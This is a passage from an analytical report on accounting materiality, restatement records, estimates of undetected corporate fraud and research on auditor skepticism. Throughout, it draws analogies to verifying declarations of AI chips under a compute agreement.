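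SAB 99 states the views of the SEC's staff and is not a Commission rule. Lynn Turner, then the chief accountant, said in the SEC's announcement that it did not break new ground, but Mondaq's *A Broader View Of Materiality* (1999), a legal commentary published that December, argued that it contained some new interpretations. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, had already made SAB 99's central point in 1980, when it stated that size alone is generally not a sufficient basis for judging materiality.

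### Deliberate misstatements below the threshold

Under SAB 99, intent may be strong evidence that a misstatement is material, but it does not automatically make it so. Managers who shift $2 million of sales from next year into this one to smooth profits presumably believe that investors would care about the difference. This inference is weaker when the motive has nothing to do with investors, as when an employee falsifies a record to hide a small theft.

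Even if the misstatement is immaterial, it may be illegal. Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act requires companies that report to the SEC to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and "in reasonable detail". Materiality does not define what is reasonable here. The standard is the level of detail that would satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs. In applying it, the SEC staff consider:

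- how significant the misstatement is;
- how it arose;
- what it would cost to correct;
- how clear the accounting rules are.

Suppose a company's billing software rounds some invoices incorrectly, overstating annual sales by $40,000, and fixing it would cost $500,000. Leaving the error alone is probably reasonable. Harold Williams, a former SEC chairman, said that "thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds." If the finance director instead adds $40,000 to sales by hand to manage profits, SEC staff think such an entry is unlikely to be reasonable, however small. Anyone who knowingly falsifies the books may also face criminal charges, but Congress chose not to criminalize insignificant or inadvertent mistakes.

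An auditor who discovers an illegal act must tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows about it, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. The duty applies even if the act has no material effect on the accounts, and even if another misstatement cancels out its effect.

The duty to keep accurate records therefore covers small deliberate falsifications that the PCAOB's definition of fraud may leave out. An AI agreement could do the same by requiring accurate chip registers as well as materially correct declarations.

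### Errors that build up over several years

A company can also make a small error every year until the total is large. In the main example in the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006), or SAB 108, a company overstates its expenses by $20 each year and adds that amount to a liability for bills it does not owe. After five years, the false liability is $100. The example does not include a materiality threshold, but suppose it is $50.

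| Year | Error arising that year | False liability at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | $20 | $40 |
| 3 | $20 | $60 |
| 4 | $20 | $80 |
| 5 | $20 | $100 |

Before SAB 108, some companies used the rollover approach, which counts only the error that arises in the current year. They would have counted $20 every year and never reached the threshold. Others used the iron curtain approach, which counts the whole error in the closing balance. They would have passed the threshold in year 3 and counted $100 in year 5.

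The iron curtain approach, in turn, can miss an error in the current year's expenses. If the company removes the whole $100 in year 5 by reducing that year's expenses, the closing balance is correct, so this approach finds no error. But only $20 of the correction belongs to year 5, so that year's expenses are $80 too low. The rollover approach would count the $80 as an error.

The SEC staff therefore ask companies to use both approaches and to adjust the accounts if the error is material under either one. If correcting the whole error at once would materially distort the current year, the company must correct its figures for earlier years, even though the error was immaterial in each of them. It can do so the next time it publishes those figures, without amending its old reports.

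Delay makes the correction harder. In year 3 the company could remove the $60 in one step, because only $40 of it belongs to earlier years. In year 4, $60 belongs to earlier years, which is over the threshold, so the company would also have to revise its old figures.

Sometimes the rollover approach gives the higher number. In SAB 108's second example, a company records $110 of the current year's sales a year early, then records $50 of next year's sales in the current year. Its sales for the current year are therefore $60 too low, while the amount customers owe it at year-end is overstated by $50. With a threshold of $55, only the rollover approach would show a material misstatement.

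Chip registers could have the same problem, because a chip that the holder leaves out when it arrives is also missing from the closing stock in every later year until it is retired.

### How companies use the thresholds

Outsiders rarely see how a company decides that an error is immaterial, but the SEC sometimes asks for an explanation and later publishes the correspondence. To study these letters, Acito and colleagues started with 2,748 errors that American companies disclosed between 2009 and 2015. The companies considered these errors immaterial to their past accounts, so they could correct them without a formal restatement. The SEC had asked for a materiality analysis in 116 cases, about 4 percent. The study could use 108 of them, because the SEC had agreed to keep the explanation confidential in the other eight.

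Many of these errors were much larger than 5 percent of earnings. In the 76 cases where the company compared the error with its earnings, half reported an effect of at least 23.7 percent in the worst-affected period, and three-quarters reported at least 7.9 percent. SAB 99 explains why a small error may be material. It doesn't explain why a large error may be immaterial, but companies argue this too, and the SEC usually accepts the argument.

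Low earnings explain some of the large percentages. An error of $1 million is 1 percent of a $100 million profit but 50 percent of a $2 million profit. In a subset of 154 quarters and years that companies revised, Acito and colleagues found that 78 were wrong by more than 5 percent of earnings, and that earnings were unusually low or close to zero in about half of those 78. The other half are harder to explain, possibly because auditors are more lenient about past years than about the year they are auditing. In the wider set of corrections, the error exceeded 5 percent of earnings in 25.9 percent of the past years that companies revised, but in only 12.6 percent of the current years in which they made a one-off adjustment.

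Companies also claimed low earnings or cash flow when the record did not support it. They described earnings or cash flow as abnormally low in 69 periods, but in 15 of these the figure was at least as high as its average over the previous three years. Excluding companies that were barely breaking even leaves 12 such cases, or 17 percent of the claims. Comparing the figures with those from the periods just before and after gives 26 percent. The SEC did not challenge any of the 69 claims.

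However, companies did not seem to hide their worst periods, since the periods they left out of their explanations had errors of about the same size as the ones they included. Only 52 percent of the explanations mentioned all nine circumstances in SAB 99. Companies most often omitted the one about whether they could have measured the item precisely. Acito and colleagues suspect that some left it out on purpose, because it often counts against the company. In 41 percent of cases, the company admitted that at least one of the nine applied and still concluded that the error was immaterial.

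The SEC challenged 17 of the 108 explanations and openly disagreed with seven, though it eventually accepted four of those. In one of the other three cases, the company gave in and publicly warned investors not to rely on its earlier accounts. In another, the company refused to do so and the SEC took no further action. In the third, the SEC did not reply.

The 23.7 percent figure should not be taken as typical, because the SEC tended to ask about larger errors. Over a longer period, the errors it asked about averaged 4.6 percent of earnings, compared with 2.9 percent for those it did not. The sample also leaves out every error that a company admitted was material. It shows how large an error some companies treated as immaterial with the SEC's consent, but not how often large errors go without a restatement.

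### How auditors set and apply them

*Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, by Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, uses more direct evidence on auditors, the actual materiality amounts in documents that the eight largest accounting firms had given to PCAOB inspectors. According to Acito and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of the paper, the amounts varied considerably around 5 percent of pre-tax earnings, mainly because auditors adjusted the earnings figure or used a different benchmark.

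These adjustments can make a large difference to materiality. If a company earns $60 million after paying $40 million to close a factory, an auditor who treats the closure as a one-off may calculate 5 percent of $100 million instead of $60 million, which raises overall materiality from $3 million to $5 million. Acito and colleagues also cite a study of British audits by Hallman and colleagues, in which about half of the auditors raised the earnings benchmark by adding back special or non-cash items. They did so more often when the company had made a loss or already reported its own adjusted profit to investors. A normal level of profit may well be a better guide to what investors care about, but raising the benchmark also lets the company leave larger errors uncorrected.

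Ho reported figures on uncorrected errors that Choudhary gave to the SEC committee in 2024. In about 2,500 audits of public companies between 2004 and 2015, auditors found no errors in 18 percent. Companies corrected none of the errors in 41 percent, some in 30 percent, and all in 10 percent. So companies corrected nothing in about half of the audits that found errors. Accounting rules allow companies to leave immaterial errors uncorrected, so this is not in itself evidence of misconduct. But Choudhary added that the errors tend to persist, which is how they build up as SAB 108 describes.

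In fewer than 1 percent of the audits, companies did not correct errors that exceeded the auditor's materiality amount. About 12 percent of these cases later led to restatements. That rate is worrying, but it is based on fewer than 25 audits, and so on at most about three restatements.

### Judgment or fixed lines

Choudhary criticizes the present system because materiality depends on context, and managers can choose the context that suits them. She did not claim to have proved that they do. Her study did not examine why large errors were left uncorrected, so she could not tell opportunism from honest misuse of the guidance.

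Companies can more easily than auditors choose a benchmark that makes an error seem small, because they usually judge an error after they know its size. An auditor first sets materiality while planning the audit, before knowing what errors will turn up. A few of the companies in the study by Acito and colleagues applied a 5 percent cutoff to assets or revenue as well as to earnings. For the median company in the sample, 5 percent of earnings was $3 million and 5 percent of assets was $84 million, so an error of $20 million would be far above the earnings cutoff but far below the asset cutoff.

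A fixed threshold would remove much of this freedom, but managers would then know exactly how much they could misstate. Levitt complained about companies that treated 5 percent as such a threshold. The FASB refused to set a general numerical standard because it thought no formula could account for everything that goes into an experienced person's judgment. It did note that regulators had set limits between 1 and 10 percent for particular disclosures.

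Percentage thresholds also miss small signs of large problems. Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, gave the committee the example of an employee who steals $50,000 from a company with $500 billion in assets. No sensible percentage would make that theft material, but he argued that management should ask what else the employee could have stolen. He made a similar point about the fake accounts that Wells Fargo employees created. A few thousand fake accounts may have looked too few to report to the board compared with the bank's millions of real ones.

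These arguments are good reasons not to treat every error below a fixed line as immaterial, but much weaker reasons to excuse errors above it. A rule could treat every misstatement above the line as material and leave auditors free to find smaller ones material because of their nature. Companies could then no longer argue that a 24 percent error does not matter, and auditors could still find a 2 percent misstatement of profit material if a finance director made it to earn a bonus.

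The main drawback of such a rule would be unnecessary restatements in years when profit is close to zero and almost any error exceeds 5 percent of it. Regulators have worried that too many small restatements confuse investors and delay more useful information, and Acito and colleagues suggest that this worry is one reason the SEC so rarely overrules companies. A benchmark more stable than profit would reduce the problem. For a large holder of chips, the number of chips is probably more stable, since it is much less likely to fall close to zero from one year to the next.

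Turner, who led the work on SAB 99, told the committee that the definition was sound and that most of the trouble lay in oversight, accountability and enforcement. He was defending his own work, but the letters partly support him. The SEC could have checked the claims of abnormally low earnings against the companies' published accounts without a new definition of materiality.

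## What restatement records show

A restatement corrects figures that a company has already published. Companies listed in the United States have to disclose their restatements, so researchers have counted thousands of them and studied what happened next. These records are good evidence of how companies correct wrong figures but weaker evidence of why the figures were wrong, and they leave out every misstatement that nobody found.

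### How a company corrects published figures

The American rules for correcting old accounts, the FASB's ASC 250, define an error as a misstatement caused by a mathematical mistake, a misapplied accounting rule, or the oversight or misuse of facts that existed at the time. This definition is wider than the auditor's because it doesn't depend on intent, so invented sales and sales added up wrongly both count as errors that a company has to correct. IAS 8, the international rule, also requires companies to restate earlier figures that contain material errors, and it counts the effects of fraud as errors.

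The form of the correction depends on materiality. Munter (2022), in *Assessing Materiality*, a statement he made as the SEC's acting chief accountant, describes two kinds of restatement, which accountants call "Big R" and "little r". Companies can deal with smaller errors through an out-of-period adjustment, which isn't a restatement because it leaves the old figures alone. Suppose a company's materiality threshold is $5 million:

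| Correction | Example | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Big R (reissuance) | It overstated last year's profit by $12 million | Reissues the old accounts and warns investors not to rely on the first version |
| Little r (revision) | It overstated profit by $2 million in each of the past four years, and removing all $8 million at once would distort this year's profit | Corrects the old figures when it next prints them beside this year's, and discloses the error |
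| Out-of-period adjustment | It overstated last year's profit by $400,000 | Makes the whole correction in this year's accounts |

A company has a separate legal duty to warn investors when its board, or an officer with the authority to decide, concludes that they should no longer rely on its published accounts. It must do so promptly under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K, the form for important news between regular reports. The duty dates from August 2004, according to Audit Analytics' *Error Corrections*. A "little r" restatement doesn't require this notice, so investors may not learn of it until they read the next set of accounts.

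The company must also review its internal controls. Munter stresses that management must start with the size of the actual error and then consider what else the same weakness could have let through. Suppose a company counted one $300,000 delivery twice because nobody compares delivery notes with the stock ledger. If the same gap could have hidden $30 million of false deliveries, the company has a "material weakness" and must disclose it to investors, even though the actual error was not material. It has to report a less serious "significant deficiency" only to the board's audit committee.

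### What the counts measure

There were 391 restatements in 2025, down 18 percent from 477 the year before, according to Ideagen's *Financial restatements report*, which uses the company's Audit Analytics database. In the past 20 years, only 2020 had fewer. The most common problem was classifying items as debt or equity (27 percent of cases), followed by revenue (14 percent). The largest class of listed companies accounted for 25.5 percent of restatements, its highest share since 2019.

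The number of restatements depends partly on what regulators and auditors are looking for, so a falling count doesn't necessarily mean that accounts are getting better. In April 2021, SEC staff issued a statement on how special purpose acquisition companies, which raise money in order to buy another business, should account for certain share options. These companies then filed more than 1,000 restatements that year, compared with 13 in 2025. Most were correcting the same technical point in 2021, so the high count doesn't show that they had suddenly become careless.

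The Center for Audit Quality's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States* leaves out 1,155 of these cases and covers the other 5,793 restatements from 2013 to 2022. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, 1,352 of the restatements covered were Big R and 4,441 were little r. The Big R share fell from 28 percent to 18 percent over the first seven years, then rose to 38 percent in 2022, though it is not yet known whether that rise began a trend.

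The Center, which represents the auditors of public companies, views the overall decline in restatements favorably. In *What ten years of restatement trends tell us* (2024), it argues that companies and auditors adapted quickly to new rules. It has some evidence that companies now catch errors sooner. The average restatement came to cover little more than one year, and in 2022, 46 percent affected only interim figures not yet audited. But the number of restatements would also fall if auditors found fewer of the errors that exist.

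Fraud was involved in 3 percent of all the restatements in the Center's study and 7 percent of the Big R ones, or roughly 175 cases, about 95 of them Big R. Even allowing for rounding, at least about 40 of the fraud cases were little r restatements, which companies use for misstatements they consider immaterial to the earlier accounts. A compute inspectorate that looked for deception only among the largest corrections would miss cases like these.

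The percentage of restatements that involve fraud can also be misleading. Scholz's *The Changing Nature and Consequences of Public Company Financial Restatements* (2008), a study for the US Treasury, found that fraud was a factor in 29 percent of restatements in 1997 but only 2 percent in 2006. Over the same period, annual restatements grew from 90 to 1,577, so the number involving fraud changed little, from about 26 to about 32. The percentage fell because companies made many more restatements for other reasons. Scholz warned that the later fraud figures might rise because she identified fraud partly from SEC enforcement cases, some of which were unfinished.

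Reports on internal controls have been little help in predicting restatements. Companies with weak controls do restate more often, but they have generally reported the weakness after announcing the restatement.

A change of auditor is a better warning sign. The PCAOB staff's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025) reports that, from 2005 to 2024, an average of 29 percent of companies with a Big R restatement had changed auditor in the year before, compared with a yearly rate of 11 percent among all companies. About 3 percent of companies a year had a Big R restatement. At these rates, about 110 of every 1,000 companies would change auditor in a year, and about 9 of those (8 percent) would then have a Big R restatement. Among the other 890, the rate would be about 2.4 percent. The difference is large, but more than nine in ten changes of auditor would not be followed by a Big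 R restatement within the year.

There are two likely explanations, and these figures can't distinguish between them. A new auditor may notice errors the old one missed, or the old auditor may have left because of a dispute over the same accounts that the company later corrected. The case of BF Borgers, an audit firm that the SEC sanctioned in May 2024, supports the first explanation. Its clients needed new auditors whether or not they had disagreed with the firm, and the National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) describes "fresh-eyes" restatements after the new auditors redid the work. However, a sanctioned auditor had probably missed more errors than most.

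### Choosing the quieter correction

Managers have reasons to prefer a little r restatement, since a Big R restatement can bring lawsuits, a fall in the share price, and demands that executives return their bonuses. Little r restatements rose from about 35 percent of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76 percent in 2020. Munter noted that some people attribute the rise to better controls and audits, but said his staff had also seen materiality analyses that seemed biased toward finding an error immaterial.

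Munter described several arguments from companies that had failed to persuade SEC staff. Some companies claimed that investors pay no attention to the incorrect line in the accounts, which would excuse an error of any size. Others said that many companies had made the same error, so it reflected a common view of the rules rather than an intention to mislead. SAB 99 accepts intent as possible evidence that a misstatement is material, but Munter refused to accept the absence of intent as evidence that a misstatement is immaterial. Likewise, if a compute declaration leaves out 20,000 chips by accident, the total is as wrong as if someone had hidden them.

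Munter was giving the views of SEC staff and published no count of biased analyses. Thompson tried to measure the problem in a doctoral dissertation, *Revisions Versus Restatements* (2017), by checking revisions against common tests of materiality, such as whether the error exceeded 5 percent of pre-tax income or let the company meet analysts' forecasts. Almost 40 percent of the revisions met at least one test. Share prices also fell more after these revisions than after the others, so investors seem to have thought they mattered.

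The 40 percent figure probably overestimates how many companies chose the wrong form, because a company may have good reasons to judge a misstatement immaterial even when it meets one of the tests. Thompson's more telling evidence concerns errors that were small in amount but met one of the other tests, where managers have the most room for judgment. Companies were more likely to revise these errors quietly if they had a policy of reclaiming executives' bonuses after a restatement, if they were under strong pressure from the stock market, or if the correction made past results look worse. They were less likely to if their auditor was an expert in the industry.

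An earlier study by Tan and Young found no evidence that managers use revisions to hide misstatements. Thompson argues that the study averaged in many revisions of truly immaterial errors, which would dilute any effect. She also considers an innocent explanation for her own results, that managers know better than outsiders how serious an error is and choose the form of correction accordingly. That would explain why they revise borderline errors, but it is hard to see why a bonus policy would make those errors less serious. Companies with such policies may differ in other ways, though, so her results give good reason to suspect that managers hide misstatements but don't prove it.

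### Sorting errors from irregularities

Restatement databases often mix honest mistakes with deception. The US Government Accountability Office's lists, which many researchers used, included both. Suppose that 60 percent of chief executives lose their jobs after an intentional misstatement and 10 percent after an honest one. If 20 of every 100 restatements are intentional, 20 percent of the chief executives lose their jobs. If only 5 of every 100 are intentional, the figure falls to 12.5 percent. A researcher who looked only at the overall rate might conclude that boards had become more forgiving, even though they were treating each kind of case as before.

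Hennes, Leone and Miller (2008), in *The importance of distinguishing errors from irregularities in restatement research*, proposed a way to separate the two. They couldn't observe what managers had intended, so they looked for signs that people close to the company suspected deception. They drew on earlier research, a large number of restatement announcements, and the advice that lawyers, auditors and the SEC give boards on how to respond to such suspicions. They classed a restatement as an irregularity, meaning an intentional misstatement, if any one of three signs was present:

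- the company used a word such as "fraud" or "irregularity" to describe the misstatement;
- the SEC or the Department of Justice investigated it;
- someone else, such as a special committee of the board, carried out an independent investigation.

They classed everything else as an error, reasoning that boards have strong legal reasons to investigate suspected deliberate misreporting but little reason to pay for an investigation into a spreadsheet mistake.

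To check the results, Hennes and colleagues looked at which restatements led to class action lawsuits alleging fraud. Most of the irregularities did, but only one of the errors did. Share prices fell by an average of 14 percent when companies announced irregularities and 2 percent when they announced errors. Separating irregularities from errors also changed conclusions about how often chief executives and finance directors lose their jobs after a restatement, and how this has changed over time.

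These averages help explain why, as Scholz found, share prices fell by about 8 percent on average after restatements in 1997 but only 2 percent in 2006. If prices had always fallen 14 percent after restatements involving fraud and 2 percent after others, the drop in fraud's share from 29 to 2 percent would by itself have reduced the average fall from about 5.5 to 2.2 percent, roughly half the observed change. Something else must account for the rest, and Scholz did find that investors' reactions to fraud itself became milder.

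### What the sorting cannot establish

The lawsuits are not a fully independent check, because lawyers who specialize in these cases read the same announcements as the researchers, and the word "fraud" or news of an SEC investigation gives them a reason to sue. Investors react to the same news. The results therefore show that the three signs identify the cases that outsiders regarded as fraud. This is useful, though outsiders can be wrong about which cases were fraud.

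Courts seldom decide whether a misstatement was intentional. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, note that intent can only be proven in court, and that all the alleged frauds in their data settled before a final verdict. One reason is that the insurance that companies buy for their directors and officers doesn't cover anyone a court convicts. Researchers therefore have no list of proven frauds to test a classification against.

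The method can misclassify restatements in both directions. It may class a restatement as an irregularity because a careful board hired investigators, even if they found only that a clerk had misread a contract. If a finance director invents sales and quietly reverses them before anyone becomes suspicious, the method will class the restatement as an error. A few wrong labels won't change the averages much in a study of hundreds of companies, but the risk of a wrong label is a serious flaw for an inspector who wants to know what happened at one company.

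Turning the signs into a formal rule would also be risky, because two of the three depend partly on what the company chooses to do. A board that wanted to avoid the label could decline to investigate and keep the word "fraud" out of its announcement. *Classifying Restatements* describes a newer method, a program that sorts restatements by the language in their announcements. It is faster than reading them by hand and more reliable than some other automated methods, but it depends even more on the company's choice of words.

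The records are another source of error. According to *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research*, most events in commonly used databases of restatements, lawsuits and SEC actions are unrelated to financial fraud, and the databases omit most of the relevant announcements. Sorting can help filter out the unrelated events, but it can't recover the missing announcements.

### How much fraud nobody detects

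Restatement records include only the misstatements that someone later found, so a doubling of restatements could mean more misstatements, more detection, or both. *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements* recommends estimating the two probabilities in a single statistical model, and re-examines three earlier studies to show that the distinction matters. Such models still depend on assumptions about which factors affect each probability.

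Dyck and colleagues instead used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest American audit firms, which audited about a fifth of large listed companies. Andersen collapsed after the energy company Enron, one of its clients, turned out to have published false accounts. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and the new auditors all had reason to check whether those companies had published false accounts too. The companies hadn't expected this scrutiny, so they couldn't have prepared for it.

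The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. It counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The reasoning rests on two assumptions:

1. Before the collapse, fraud was as common among Andersen's clients as among other companies.
2. After the collapse, all the fraud at Andersen's former clients came to light.

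If both are true, the rate of discovery among former Andersen clients is the true rate of fraud, and one can calculate the normal chance of detection:

*chance of detection = discovery rate at other companies ÷ discovery rate at former Andersen clients*

The published totals imply about 51 restatements among the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4 percent) and about 117 among the other 2,404 (4.9 percent). The second rate is 0.34 times the first, so only about a third of these misstatements would have come to light in normal times.

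| Measure of misconduct | Cases | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors detected | 21 | 0.29 |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement cases | 59 | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues prefer the first two measures because new auditors were more likely to find accounting problems than misconduct such as secret price-fixing. Together, the two measures give a detection rate of 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent.

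The second assumption is almost certainly false, since no amount of scrutiny finds everything, but that strengthens the conclusion. If the new auditors missed some fraud, the true rate was higher than the one they found, and the normal chance of detection was below a third.

The first assumption matters more, because if Andersen's clients really were more dishonest than other companies, the method would overestimate hidden fraud elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other companies in 1998–2000 on eight measures of fraud or fraud risk, and Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. They repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, after the extra attention had faded, and again found no significant difference. This is good evidence, but some of the measures count only detected fraud, so a lenient auditor's clients could score well because less of their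 fraud was found.

The evidence that much misreporting stays hidden is stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of one-third. The estimate for fraud that auditors detected rests on 21 cases, about 7 of them at former Andersen clients. Two fewer cases at those clients would have raised the estimate from 0.29 to 0.41. The restatement figure rests on many more cases, but some of those were probably honest disagreements in which a new auditor read the rules more strictly.

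Dyck and colleagues then estimated that 10 percent of large companies are committing fraud in an average year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 14 percent. They divided the share of large companies engaged in conduct later alleged to be securities fraud, about 3.4 percent, by a detection rate of 0.33. Using 0.47, the detection rate for securities fraud lawsuits themselves, would give about 7 percent and still imply that most fraud goes undetected. They reject that rate as too high, because the extra scrutiny was less likely to expose frauds outside the accounts.

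An inspectorate for AI chips could make this kind of estimate without waiting for a scandal. It could inspect a random sample of declared sites much more closely and compare the results with those of routine checks. Because the sample would be drawn from a list of declared sites, the estimate would not cover undeclared ones.

### Recovering pay without deciding fault

When intent is hard to establish, a regulator can instead correct the harm without deciding who was to blame. The SEC did this for executive pay in October 2022 when it adopted Rule 10D-1, which requires listed companies to recover bonuses that executives received because of misstated figures. The rule covers both mistakes and misconduct, even if the executive had no part in the misstatement.

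According to Nelson Mullins' *Clawback Enforcement Under SEC Rule 10D-1* (2025), the company looks back over the three financial years before the date it had to prepare a restatement, works out what each executive would have received under the corrected figures, and recovers the difference. Suppose a chief executive's bonus is 1 percent of profit, and the company corrects its profit from $100 million to $90 million. The bonus should have been $900,000 instead of $1 million, so the chief executive owes $100,000. If the bonus was a fixed $500,000 for reaching $100 million in profit, the chief executive owes all of it.

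The three years are counted from the date when a company's board concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that a restatement was necessary, so the company can't avoid recovery by delaying the decision. If a court or regulator ordered a restatement earlier, the date of that order applies instead. There are narrow exceptions, such as when recovery would cost more than the sum at stake.

Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, argued that executives were never entitled to this money, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rules On Compensation Clawbacks*. On this view, having to repay it is no more a punishment than having to return a bank's overpayment. The two commissioners who voted against the rule thought it too broad and prescriptive.

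The rule covers both Big R and little r restatements, which removes one motive Thompson identified for choosing little r. But an error small enough for an out-of-period adjustment doesn't trigger recovery, so executives may still gain by arguing that an error belongs in that category.

Companies have rarely had to recover executives' pay so far. In 2025, 235 companies marked their annual reports to show that they had corrected an earlier error, and 90 reported that the correction required them to analyze executives' pay. Only eight invoked their recovery policies, up from two in 2024, and another four had not finished their analysis. The low number doesn't show whether companies are avoiding the rule, because many errors have no effect on bonuses.

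Recovery is also a poor deterrent by itself. Suppose an executive gains $300,000 from false figures and has a one in three chance of being caught. If getting caught only means returning the money, the executive keeps $200,000 on average and is never worse off for having tried. Penalties for fraud are therefore still necessary, and those do require proof of intent.

A compute agreement could likewise require a party to add omitted chips to its declaration and give up an equal amount of computing time, whatever the reason for the omission, and penalize only proven deception. Giving up computing time would be a less exact remedy than returning a bonus, because a party that had already trained a model on the undeclared chips would still have the model.

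On November 13, 2026, the SEC proposed removing the boxes that companies check on the covers of their annual reports, along with some related disclosures. The duty to recover pay would not change, according to Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026). Comments are due by January 19, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Securities And Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul* (2026). If the SEC adopts the proposal, researchers will lose the simplest way to count how many companies correct an error and how many of those examine their executives' pay.

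## What research on professional skepticism shows

Restatement records suggest that auditors miss many misstatements, but not why. To find out why, researchers give auditors an invented company, vary one detail of the case or the instructions, and compare the results. Much of this work concerns professional skepticism, which means a questioning mind, alertness to signs of misstatement and critical assessment of evidence. Auditing standards require skepticism in every audit, but researchers and regulators disagree about how suspicious an auditor should be before seeing any sign of a problem.

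### Neutrality and presumptive doubt

A neutral auditor assumes neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest. An auditor with presumptive doubt assumes some dishonesty until evidence shows otherwise. The two differ mainly in how much evidence they need before they stop checking. Suppose a stock ledger lists 1,000 pumps, the warehouse holds 990, and the manager explains that ten are out on loan. Both auditors would check the explanation, but the neutral one might accept a signed loan form that matches the company's other records, while the doubting one would want the borrower to confirm the loan directly.

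Researchers disagree about what skepticism is. In *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*, Nolder and Kadous (2018) report that some treat it as a personality trait, while others call an auditor more skeptical if he or she rates a misstatement as more likely or demands more evidence. They associate the second approach with a 2009 review by Nelson. It fits the view of skepticism as presumptive doubt better than the view of it as neutrality, because it counts extra suspicion as extra skepticism even when the accounts are correct.

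Extra suspicion can help auditors catch more fraud, but it can also produce more false alarms. Suppose, using invented rates, that auditors face 1,000 discrepancies, of which 50 are fraudulent. A neutral auditor catches 80 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest, raising 40 true alarms and 95 false ones. A doubting auditor applies the same checks but needs less evidence to raise an alarm. This auditor catches 96 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags 40 percent of the rest, raising 48 true alarms and 380 false ones.

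| Stance | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30 percent |
| Presumptive doubt | 48 | 2 | 380 | 11 percent |

The doubting auditor catches eight more frauds but raises 285 more false alarms, or about 36 for each extra fraud. That is worthwhile only if missing a fraud does more harm than 36 unnecessary investigations. The ratio depends on how common fraud is. If 500 of the 1,000 discrepancies were fraudulent, the doubting auditor would catch 80 more frauds and raise 150 more false alarms, or about two for each extra fraud. So presumptive doubt makes most sense where the risk of fraud is already high, or where a single missed fraud would be very harmful.

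Most alarms are false under either stance, so an alarm justifies an investigation but is not itself a finding. Even with the neutral auditor's checks, an inspectorate that treated every alarm as proof would accuse 95 innocent parties along with 40 guilty ones.

An auditor can also improve without becoming more suspicious, by getting better at telling fraud from innocent discrepancies. This would catch more frauds without raising more false alarms. Many experiments measure only whether auditors became more suspicious, which is easier to observe but doesn't show whether they got better at telling the two apart.

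### Skepticism as a personality trait

If skepticism is a lasting trait, audit firms could test for it when they hire. The best-known test is the Hurtt Professional Skepticism Scale, a questionnaire that Hurtt published in 2010. It measures six characteristics:

- a questioning mind;
- willingness to suspend judgment until there is enough evidence;
- a desire for knowledge;
- an understanding of other people's motives;
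- self-esteem;
- autonomy.

The last two are on the list because an auditor who notices a problem also has to pursue it when a confident finance director denies it. Hurtt's scale reflects neutrality, since a high scorer withholds judgment and does not assume that managers lie. Researchers have measured presumptive doubt by reversing the scores on the Rotter scale, a general questionnaire about trust, so that the least trusting people count as the most skeptical.

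One early result supported the view that skepticism is a trait. In a 2015 study by Hurtt and colleagues, auditors who scored higher on trait skepticism found more inconsistencies when they reviewed files from debt and inventory audits, according to the International Federation of Accountants' summary *Research Insights Auditor Professional Skepticism Part III*.

The wider evidence is much weaker. Khan and Oczkowski (2021), in *The link between trait and state professional skepticism*, combined experimental correlations between people's trait scores and the skepticism they showed in a task, and found no noticeable relationship on average. The correlation was stronger among graduate auditors than among seasoned professionals, perhaps because experience and firm procedures reduce the influence of personality. It was weaker in low-risk cases and when researchers used the reversed trust scale.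 There could still be a real relationship in some settings, but an average near zero is a poor basis for choosing auditors by questionnaire.

Some large firms have nevertheless used Hurtt's scale in training, telling staff their scores and prompting the low scorers to be more skeptical. Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey tested the two parts of this practice in *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms’ Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*. Participants filled in Hurtt's questionnaire and, a week later, examined two simulated cases in which a customer's reply to the auditor disagreed with the company's record of what the customer owed. Some participants had received their scores, some the prompt, some both and some neither.

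The prompt made participants' judgments more accurate without adding work, whereas learning their personality test scores only led them to do more work. The scores did not predict how skeptically people behaved, so the firms may have been giving staff inaccurate feedback. If these results hold up, a simple reminder does more good than a personality test. But a week is a short time, and the prompt may lose its effect if staff hear it before every audit.

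### How supervisors treat a fruitless investigation

In the calculation above, 95 of the neutral auditor's 135 alarms, or 70 percent, lead to an investigation that finds no fraud. A junior auditor who raises such alarms is doing the job properly, but the investigations take time and may annoy the client. How supervisors react probably affects whether juniors keep raising them.

Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, studied this with 96 audit seniors, who supervise junior staff, at one international firm. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 89 more experienced seniors from two large firms. Each senior in the replication read about Sam, a junior auditor checking the revenue of a sporting goods division. The division's sales had risen about 7 percent, while its workforce and production space had each shrunk about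 20 percent. Sam noticed the mismatch, did extra testing and went over the time budget.

All the seniors learned that the division had moved some operations overseas, which explained the mismatch. About half then read that the revenue figure was correct. The others read that the overseas operation had recorded revenue too early, which meant Sam had found a significant misstatement. In both versions, Sam had seen the same warning sign and responded to it the same way.

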